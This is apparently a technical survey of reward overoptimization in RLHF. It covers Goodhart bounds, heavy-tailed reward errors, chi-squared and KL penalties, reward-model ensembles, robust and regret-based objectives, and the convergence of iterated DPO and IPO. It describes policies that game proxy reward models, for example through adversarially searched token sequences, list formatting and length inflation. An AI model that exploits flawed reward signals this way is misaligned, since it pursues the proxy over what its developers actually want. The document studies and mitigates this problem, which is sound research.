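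In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal, each extra point of proxy reward changes the true reward by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points on average, where a and b are the variances of the true reward and the error, and c is their covariance. This value is positive for any covariance if a exceeds b, but it can be negative if b exceeds a. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point on average.

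The heavy-tailed case is worse. The true reward averages 1, and large errors tend to fall on poor responses. With an error tail of t^(−3), responses whose error exceeds 10 have an average true reward of only 0.001. With a lighter tail of t^(−6), that average falls to 0.000001. How errors relate to response quality can therefore matter more than how heavy their tail is.

### The tails of real reward models

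Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal for Starling on the Llama texts and for the Pythia model on random tokens, but an outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if an equally heavy-tailed true reward cancelled them.

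However, a sample of 16,000 responses shows little about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can concentrate on an event about that rare with a KL divergence of log 16,000, or 9.7 nats. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy further than that. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.24, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. The sequence is therefore of little use for exploiting the reward model, though they note that a stronger search might find a better one.

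In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they attacked a reward model by searching for weaknesses token by token, the rewards were heavy-tailed. Training also searches for high-scoring text, so the tail found by search is the relevant one, and tests on random or ordinary text can miss it.

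Clipping the scores can limit the rise in error. If a cap keeps every error in the earlier example between 1 and 10, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in mean error at 0.03 nats to about 1.2, compared with 1,500 without the cap. Strictly speaking, no reward model has a heavy tail, because a finite set of possible texts has a highest score. Kwa and colleagues count a tail as heavy in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to a large enough value.

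Clipping hides differences among responses above the cap. Where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, an agent trained on clipped rewards would ignore the largest gains and losses. Developers also need to clip each response's score rather than the average. Kwa and colleagues show that if developers maximize a bounded function of the average, rare extreme exploits can push that function near its maximum with almost no increase in KL divergence, leaving little reason to improve anything else. Clipping also doesn't address failures caused by dependence, as in the medical example, where the rewards are already bounded.

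### A bound that needs only a finite variance

A different bound survives heavy tails. Let m be the mean error under the reference policy. Because the probability changes π − π_ref sum to zero, the rise in mean error equals the sum of (π − π_ref) · (e − m) over all responses. Write each term as

[√π_ref · (e − m)] · [(π − π_ref)/√π_ref].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the root sums of squares, so

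E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √(χ² · Var_ref(e)).

The true gain thus falls short of the proxy gain by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the error variance. This bound doesn't involve an exponential of the error, so the error only needs to have finite variance. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a close variant, with 1 + χ² in place of χ² and the mean squared error in place of the variance.

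An error with the t^(−3) tail has a variance of 0.75. For best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, χ² is 499 and the bound limits the rise in mean error to 19.3. The actual rise is 12.0, even when responses are selected purely for high error. Best-of-n cannot multiply any response's probability by more than n, so it cannot move much probability into the far tail. Zhang and colleagues prove that for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1, the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). They prove a matching limit for policies constrained by Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes log(1 + χ²).

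In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan apply the same inequality to a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive under a base policy, which here is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Their theorem states that

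(true gain)/s_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain)/s_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where s_true and s_proxy are the two standard deviations under the base policy. The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain. This version also allows the proxy to be on a different scale from the true reward.

In the medical example, the error has a standard deviation of 0.65 and ρ is 0.38. The table gives the mean true reward that each bound guarantees.

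| β | χ² | KL bound | Error-variance bound | Correlation bound | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | −0.59 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 13.7 | −0.96 | −0.72 | −1.47 | −0.71 |

The reference policy's mean true reward is 0.40, so the correlation bound certifies an improvement at β = 2 and β = 1, while the KL bound never does. The correlation bound cannot always certify one, however. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy could improve both rewards but no policy raises their lower bound above zero.

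The example is also small and close to its reference policy. For any policy, χ² is at least e^KL − 1, so at 10 nats the error-variance bound allows a shortfall of at least 148 standard deviations of the error. At the 200 nats that Wolf and colleagues reached, it allows more than 10⁴³. The corresponding multipliers in the KL bound for sub-Gaussian errors are 4.5 and 20. Chi-squared guarantees are therefore useful for a few nats at most, unless the error variance is tiny.

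A tiny variance is hard to confirm. The earlier one-in-a-million response, overrated by 3, adds only 0.000009 to the variance, and developers would probably miss it. A policy that always gave that response would have a χ² of about a million, so omitting the 0.000009 would make the calculated bound too low by 3. The bound is correct for the true variance, but developers who used their estimate would get a false guarantee.

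### Coverage

The quantity 1 + χ² also measures coverage, meaning how well data from the reference policy represent another policy. It equals the average of π/π_ref over responses from π. Its value is 1 for the reference policy itself and 1/p for a policy that always gives one response to which the reference policy assigns probability p. Some theoretical guarantees require all-policy coverage, which means the data must represent every policy that training might produce, including the bad ones. Others require only single-policy coverage, where the data need to represent just the good policy that one hopes to match.

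Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a single-policy guarantee for a modified form of DPO called chi-squared preference optimization. With n comparisons sampled from the reference policy, and β tuned to a comparison policy π*, the shortfall in mean true reward relative to π* is at most about

K · √(C(π*) · log(N/δ) / n),

where C is the coverage coefficient, N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and K is a constant. If π* is the reference policy, C is 1, so with enough data the tuned policy cannot be much worse than its starting point.

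The proof works because the penalty grows at least as fast as the damage it insures against. For an error variance v and any β,

√(χ² · v) ≤ β · χ² + v/(4β).

Subtracting β · χ² from the proxy reward therefore offsets the error at any distance from the reference policy, except for a remainder of v/(4β) that doesn't depend on the policy. A KL penalty cannot do this because χ² can be 10¹² when the KL divergence is 0.03.

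The method changes one line of DPO. Where DPO's loss has log(π/π_ref), the new loss has π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which corresponds to a penalty of β · (½χ² + KL). The KL part keeps every probability above zero, as DPO's derivation requires. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The combined penalty limits that factor to roughly 11.

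Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses. A safe response has probability ½ and true reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with true reward 1 and the other with 0. The fourth response also has true reward 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the data include neither rare response about 14 percent of the time, and the reward model may then score the rare response with true reward 0 highest. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty then puts 96 percent of the probability on that response, and the mean true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The combined penalty puts only 0.5 percent on it, and the mean true reward rises to 0.50. A larger β would prevent the KL penalty's failure here, but Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty fails at every β.

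The theorem is far from giving developers a bound they could use. K contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. This factor is about 22,000 when R = 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. The best β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. The theorem also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve single-policy coverage for arbitrary preferences.

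The KL guarantee also depends on the comparisons coming from the reference policy. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study comparisons from other sources, such as a public dataset. They describe two kinds of reward hacking, both caused by chance when responses appear in few comparisons. In Type I, a poor response wins its comparisons by luck and the policy shifts toward it. In Type II, a good response loses by luck and the policy shifts away from it. Such luck is common, since a response whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins a single comparison 27 percent of the time.

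For datasets of any size, Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases with three responses in which DPO and IPO, at any regularization weight, fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of about 10 percent. Chi-squared preference optimization fails in the same way for β up to 1/3. In a Type II case, a policy that starts out as the best available loses more than 0.1 with the same probability. They point out that this does not contradict Huang and colleagues. If the data don't come from the reference policy, closeness to that policy no longer indicates which responses the data cover.

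Iterative training can create this mismatch because its comparisons come from several policies, but it can also improve coverage. In the medical example, the policy at β = 0.25 has a coefficient of 14.7 relative to data from the reference policy, but 1.8 relative to data from the policy at β = 0.5. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the coefficient, so one intermediate round cuts it by a factor of about eight. Pooling is a safe way to get this benefit. If a quarter of the pooled comparisons come from the supervised model, no policy's coefficient can exceed four times what that model's data alone would give, whereas training on only the newest comparisons has no such limit. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all comparisons worked best.

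### KL and chi-squared penalties in training

Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, their method's win rate was 56.5 percent and DPO's was 55.8, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the rates were 48 and 38 percent. At β = 0.005, DPO fell to 15 percent after one pass and 0.5 percent after four, while the new method stayed above 50. The new method was therefore more robust to a badly chosen β or too much training, though the two methods' best win rates were similar. It also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

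A fairer test compares the two penalties at about the same distance. In the medical example, a pure chi-squared penalty that allows 0.82 nats gives B a probability of 0.72 and C 0.28, for a mean true reward of 0.44. The KL penalty at 0.80 nats gives a mean true reward of 0.09, while its proxy reward is only 0.06 higher than under the chi-squared penalty. The form of the penalty therefore matters here, but a weak enough chi-squared penalty still puts all the probability on C.

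Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments, including an RLHF setup with a gold model. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
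| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Except in the gridworld, using some penalty matters far more than which penalty is used. In RLHF, the difference of 0.13 between the KL and chi-squared results is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which developers cannot do, so the experiments test the form of the penalty and not the theorem's guarantee.

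The table's results for the first four environments use penalties on a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. RLHF usually penalizes changes in the choice of action instead. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an agent that acts over many steps. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy but took patients far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty of the usual kind on action choices, whether KL or chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. When they penalized only the situations visited, not the actions, KL did better than chi-squared in two of the four environments.

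## Do explicit sets of possible rewards give a better guarantee?

Developers can also train the policy for the worst case over an explicit set of possible reward functions, as in the hedged version of the medical example. Engineers design robust controllers this way. The adversary implied by the KL penalty is equally strong for good and bad reward models, but an explicit set can be wide where labels are scarce and narrow elsewhere. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a minimal example of why this is useful. One response scores slightly higher than another, but its score is much less certain. RLHF and DPO still favor the higher-scoring response because they treat the estimated reward as exact.

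Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so it makes sense to apply the worst case to the gain over the reference policy:

maximize over π the minimum over r in U of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy scores exactly 0 here for every r, so the best policy's worst case is at least 0. If U contains the true reward (the only demanding condition), the best policy's true gain is therefore at least β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. This guarantee has no error term and assumes nothing about tails.

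### One formula for combining reward models

Most attempts to represent doubt about rewards use an ensemble, a group of reward models that usually differ only in their random seeds. Each response then has a distribution p of scores instead of a single score. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the adversary that lowers doubtful scores swaps p for another distribution q and pays β per nat of KL divergence, which makes the response worth

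minimum over q of E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p).

The rearrangement that solved the training objective works here too, with the sign of r reversed. The expression equals β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)], where q* is p with each probability multiplied by exp(−r/β) and rescaled. Its minimum, at q = q*, is the effective reward:

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Three common rules for combining scores follow from this formula. For large β, r̃ is close to the mean score minus variance/(2β). Dropping the variance term gives the mean. Keeping it gives the variance-penalized rule, which is exact when the scores are normally distributed. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the exponential average, and r̃ approaches the minimum score.

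Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1, so the mean is 1.4.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Variance-penalized shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −0.84 | −6.60 |

At β = 0.25 the shortcut gives a value lower than any of the ten scores, so no weighted average of the models could produce it. At β = 1 its value is too high because it ignores the skew in the scores. The paper still recommends the shortcut for small ensembles, which can't reliably show the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 percent.

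The formula also amounts to averaging the models' effects on the policy. If the policy were trained on one model's scores alone, the exact solution would multiply the response's probability by exp(score/β) before rescaling. At β = 1, eight of the models would multiply it by 7.4 and two by 0.37. Averaging the scores uses the geometric mean of these factors, 4.1, while the effective reward uses their harmonic mean, 1.5. The paper also treats the policy as a Bayesian posterior to derive an optimistic rule, which uses the arithmetic mean, 6.0. The caution therefore comes from choosing to assume an adversary, since the same uncertainty can also raise a score.

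An ensemble of K models gives a lower bound on true reward if, for every response, at least one model's score is no higher than the true reward. The true reward is then at least the minimum score, and the effective reward r̃ exceeds that minimum by at most β · log K. The policy's mean true reward is therefore at least its mean effective reward minus β · log K, which is 0.23 for ten models and β = 0.1.

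The models must also share a zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that each model may add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. The paper fixes the constants by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

### What ensembles catch and what they miss

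In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

Under best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance did not lead to overoptimization, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also took a KL weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues kept the reward models fixed and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers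 retrain them. In later iterated experiments, Wolf and colleagues found a benefit mainly with larger proxies.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members shared it. In best-of-n summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model.

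But some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human-labeled data to about 50 percent, whether they used the ensemble or most of its members alone. Summaries doubled in length, except those trained for factual accuracy, which became short and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The effective reward cannot correct an error that all the members share. If all ten models give a response 2 and its true reward is −1, r̃ is 2 at every β.

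Ensembles also require extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) attaches five scoring heads to one shared network. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the most confident head supplies the nominal reward. The policy maximizes a weighted average of its nominal and worst-case objectives because Yan and colleagues expect the worst case alone to give mediocre results everywhere.

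The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. With a weight of 0.6 on the nominal reward, average accuracy was 1.4 percent higher than under ordinary RLHF after 200 steps and 2.0 percent higher after 800. These benchmarks measure ability, so the results provide little evidence about the true reward that a preference model stands for. Heads that share a network are also likely to have the same errors.

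Part of the benefit of worst-case training may be that the policy learns less from a bad reward model. In another of their experiments, every head gave random scores, and 200 steps of training damaged the policy. Using the minimum of the random scores did less damage, and a constant reward did the least. The minimum of several random scores varies less than a single score, so it is closer to a constant, and the policy learns nothing from a constant reward.

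### Regret instead of value

Worst-case value can be low because a policy is bad or because every policy would do badly under that reward function. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore minimize worst-case regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same reward function. Their set, a Wasserstein ball, allows any change to a prompt's proxy scores as long as the absolute changes add up to at most δ. If response i has proxy score s_i and probability p_i, the two approaches become:

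robust value: maximize (mean proxy reward) − δ · max p_i

robust regret: maximize (mean proxy reward) − max (s_i − δ · p_i).

Robust value penalizes the largest probability, whichever response has it, so it tends to split probability equally among the top few responses. Robust regret takes the scores into account when spreading probability. In the medical example, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and δ = 2, robust value gives B and C a probability of 0.50 each, while robust regret gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

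Wang and colleagues prove that robust regret yields at least as much true reward as robust value if the proxy ranks every response correctly, but the proxy in the medical example does not. The set contains the true rewards once δ reaches 3, and robust regret then gives B a probability of 1/3 and C a probability of 2/3. The mean true reward is −0.33, compared with 0.40 for the reference policy. The regret guarantee still holds, because it limits regret to 1.33 and the best response is worth exactly 1.33 more than this policy. A regret bound can therefore allow a large loss relative to the reference policy, which appears in neither formula. As δ grows, both methods approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses, which for a language model means random text.

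The practical algorithm adds a bonus to sampled responses that score well but have low probability, and it enlarges δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and scored it with a separate gold model over five seeds. The peak gain in gold reward was 1.43 with robust regret, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO, 1.00 with a variance-penalized ensemble and 0.79 with robust value. Robust regret and robust value peaked at about the same KL divergence, 32 and 33 nats, so staying closer to the initial policy does not explain robust value's smaller gain. All the methods can deteriorate if the policy keeps moving, and developers without a gold model would not know when to stop.

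### Could a small error reverse the update?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) defines its uncertainty set in terms of the reward model's parameters. In GRPO-style training, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group sampled for the same prompt. Training makes the response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the advantage's sign.

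A typical reward model turns a response into a list of features h and then takes a weighted sum of them. Changing the weights by a vector v changes the advantage by v · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. This change is at most the length of v times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change in the weights that can flip the sign of an advantage A therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

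If the weights may be wrong by up to ε, the worst-case advantage is A · (1 − ε/Δ). Take two responses with an advantage of 0.5, one at a distance of 2 from the group average and the other at a distance of 10. Dividing the advantage by the distance gives radii Δ of 0.25 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the first response's worst-case advantage is 0.3 and the second's is −0.5, so training now makes the second response less likely.

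Each response has its own adversary here, which is more pessimistic than having one adversary choose a single set of weights for the whole group. But Ono and colleagues show that the shared adversary adds the same correction to every response's update, so it can't separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

A gold model compared each policy's output with a human-written reference. For a 1-billion-parameter policy writing summaries, it preferred the policy's output 60 percent of the time with the new method, 47 percent with the single-model uncertainty method, 21 percent with a variant of GRPO and 6 percent with a variance-penalized ensemble. The new method had the highest rate in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, its rate was 66 percent, compared with 78 percent for a method that discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data. Every method's settings were chosen using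 the gold model. At a KL weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the new method.

The radius certifies that small changes to the reward model would not reverse the sign of an advantage, but that sign can still be wrong. In the medical example, the mean proxy reward under the reference policy is 0.55, so the advantages of B and C are about 0.45 and 1.45. Only C's advantage has the wrong sign, yet C gets the larger radius unless its features are more than three times as far from the average as B's. A large, systematic error can therefore look more trustworthy than a small advantage with the correct sign.

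### Letting the comparisons define the set

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid a sharp boundary around the set. Their adversary may choose any reward function in a broad class but pays for fitting the labeled comparisons badly. They solve

maximize over π the minimum over r of w · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + (loss of r on the comparisons),

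where w sets the adversary's strength and the baseline policy is, for example, the distribution of preferred responses in the data.

This looks hard to train, but if the reward class is convex, one can choose the reward function first and the policy second. The exact solution then gives the best policy for each r. Writing r in terms of that policy, as DPO does, cancels the log Z terms and leaves

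(DPO loss) + w · β · E_base[−log π(y | x)].

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on baseline responses. Developers had already combined this loss with DPO's, and the derivation explains why the combination helps. The adversary raises the baseline's reward relative to the policy's, and a higher reward for baseline responses corresponds to a policy that produces them more often. The supervised term also counters DPO's tendency to leave probability on unjudged responses. If the data contain a single comparison, won by response a, only a policy that always gives a minimizes the combined loss. Liu and colleagues also report better results than DPO when training two 7-billion-parameter chat models.

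Their theorem compares the learned policy with any policy π* that one might hope to match. With n comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, the shortfall in mean true reward is at most

[0.61 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √L + KL(π* ‖ π_ref)] / √n.

L is the logarithm of the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class, divided by the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage by comparing how far a reward function in the class can misjudge the advantage of π* over the baseline with how far it misjudges typical pairs in the data. Single-policy coverage is enough, as it was for Huang and colleagues, except that the data must also cover the baseline. But if some reward function agrees with the true reward on all such pairs and still overrates the baseline relative to π*, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

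The theorem also requires the true reward to belong to the class, and a large class makes the bound weak. With R = 1, C = 1, L = 100 and a KL divergence of 1 nat, the theorem bounds the shortfall after 100,000 comparisons at 0.54, more than half the range of the reward. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes over ten million comparisons. Even 100 is a low value for L, since L grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters and reward models often have billions.

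### Structured and unstructured uncertainty

Control engineers use two types of uncertainty set. An unstructured set limits only the size of the error, while a structured set also specifies where the error can occur. For the heated room, an engineer using an unstructured set might assume only that the hourly temperature is within 2 degrees of the model's prediction. With a structured set, the engineer might assume that the radiator's strength is between 0.25 and 0.75 and that everything else is as modeled.

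The medical example shows how much structure matters. The table uses the worst-case gain over the reference policy, without a KL penalty.

| Possible errors in the proxy scores | Contains the true reward? | Probabilities of A, B, C | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any scores, 1.5 in total | No | 0, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Any scores, 3 in total | Yes | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
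| Only C, overrated by up to 3 | Yes | 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No unstructured set of this kind gives a useful guarantee here. Such a set must have a size of at least 3 to contain the true reward, but a size of 2 already rules out every improvement. The structured set allows an equally large error in C and still permits most of the possible improvement, because it leaves the comparison between A and B unchanged.

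Sets based on correlation have the same difficulty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward function that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy. A policy is certain to improve under every reward function in this set only if its proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), the same threshold as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For best-of-n sampling with normally distributed scores, best-of-4 meets this condition when ρ is above 0.42, but best-of-1,000 needs ρ to be nearly 0.99. Guaranteeing improvement under strong optimization therefore requires an almost perfect proxy if the part of the reward that the proxy doesn't explain is unrestricted.

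The same paper considers a structured set, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This narrows the adversary's choices, but developers have to know the relevant features in advance. An ensemble covers only errors on which its members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found the list-formatting habit by examining what the policy wrote after training. Neither an ensemble nor a feature set that left out formatting would have covered it. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in their labeled data, so the habit was hard to predict from the labels.

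## When does the repeated loop settle, and on what?

The guarantees so far cover one round of optimization against a given reward function or set of reward functions. When developers repeat the rounds, each policy shapes the data for the next one. The policies may then converge, cycle or concentrate on a single response. Even if they converge, the policy they settle on may not have a high true reward.

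### Inside one round

With a direct method, even a single round may have no resting point. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, follow the margin m of one labeled pair, which is the log-odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference policy. When training takes very small steps, the margin changes at the rate

DPO: dm/dt = β · σ(−βm)

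IPO: dm/dt = β − 2β²m,

in units of time that absorb the learning rate.

IPO's margin stops growing at m = 1/(2β), the finite target that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built into the loss. DPO's margin keeps growing at a shrinking rate, roughly as (1/β) · log(β²t). At β = 0.1, IPO's margin settles at 5, or odds of 148 to 1. DPO's odds have no limit, and late in training they grow about 1,000-fold each time the training time doubles.

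When labelers disagree, the margin also settles under DPO. If a fraction ε of the labels favor the less preferred response, the margin settles at (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε) under DPO and at (1 − 2ε)/(2β) under IPO. With 10 percent dissent and β = 0.1, the margin is about 22 under DPO and 4 under IPO. DPO's value is the exact solution for the Bradley–Terry model, in which a 90 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2.

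Developers can also create the resting point by treating a small share of the labels as if they were flipped. Xu and colleagues did this with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference policy. Treating 5 percent of the labels this way gave the highest mean score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, among the methods they compared for each of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Their equations describe one pair in isolation, but real pairs share a network, so they fit a constant to match the theory to full training runs. Because the pairs share a network, the hardest ones can also dominate later updates, which can shrink margins the policy has already learned.

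A finite margin doesn't show that DPO favors the better response. If 90 percent of labelers prefer the worse response, DPO settles at a margin of 22 nats in its favor, and this margin is as stable as one favoring the better response would be. If the labels are unanimous, the margin grows until the developer stops the round, so the result of the whole loop depends on the number of training steps as well as on β.

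### A loop gain for repeated IPO

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when every round reaches IPO's exact optimum. It represents people's preferences for one prompt as a matrix P, where P_ij is the probability that people prefer response i to response j. It does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

Three settings define their loop. The update strength η is 1/β, as before. The refresh weight α determines how closely the reference follows the policy: at 0 the reference stays fixed, and at 1 the latest policy replaces it every round. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of the compared responses that come from the latest policy, while the rest come from a fixed policy π₀. Each round then produces

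log π_(t+1) = α log π_t + (1 − α) log π_ref + η · Pμ_t + constant,

where μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀ is the mixture that supplies the responses. Pμ_t lists the win rate of each response against an opponent drawn from that mixture. IPO therefore uses a win rate between 0 and 1 as its reward, and this reward changes as the opponents change, even if people's preferences stay the same.

To find the loop gain, start the loop from two different policies and follow the difference between their log-probabilities for one round. The refreshed reference carries over a fraction α of the difference. The rest travels through the comparisons. A difference of size d in log-probabilities changes the probabilities by at most d/2, the mixture passes on a share λ of that, and the preference matrix stretches it by at most ‖P − ½‖. This is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector,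 after subtracting ½ from every entry. Finally, the update multiplies the result by η. The loop is therefore a contraction if

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

and Chen and colleagues prove that it then converges to the same policy from every start. The distances here are Euclidean distances between log-probabilities, after subtracting each policy's average log-probability.

The condition has the form of the small-gain theorem. Dividing by 1 − α turns it into

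[1/(1 − α)] · [(ηλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖] < 1.

The first factor is the gain of the reference's memory, because a constant push adds up to 1 + α + α² + … times its size. The second is the gain of the path through the comparisons. This is a nonlinear version of the theorem, as preference optimization requires.

Suppose people's preferences form a cycle in which they choose the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each 80 percent of the time. Each of these probabilities is 0.3 above an even split, and ‖P − ½‖ is 0.52. The policy that gives each response probability 1/3 is a resting point. For α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the table shows the theorem's bound on the loop gain and the actual factor by which a small disturbance near the resting point changes each round.

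| η | β | Limit on loop gain | Actual factor near rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.54 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 2.06 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.10 | 1.80 |

The theorem guarantees convergence for η below 1.9. Chen and colleagues prove that for η above 5 the policy spirals away from the resting point and keeps oscillating. For η between 1.9 and 5, small disturbances die out, but the theorem does not rule out cycles that begin far from the resting point. At η = 6 one cycle takes between five and six rounds, so a four-round experiment like that of Wolf and colleagues would not show a complete one. With a fully refreshed reference (α = 1), the resting point is unstable for every η, however small.

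DPO is more sensitive than IPO. In the same example, it starts to oscillate at η = 1.25 because it works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as probabilities near an even split. At β = 0.1 and with only on-policy data, a strong enough cycle causes oscillation even with a fixed reference. IPO starts to oscillate at an edge of 0.17, and DPO at only 0.04, which is a cycle of 54 percent majorities.

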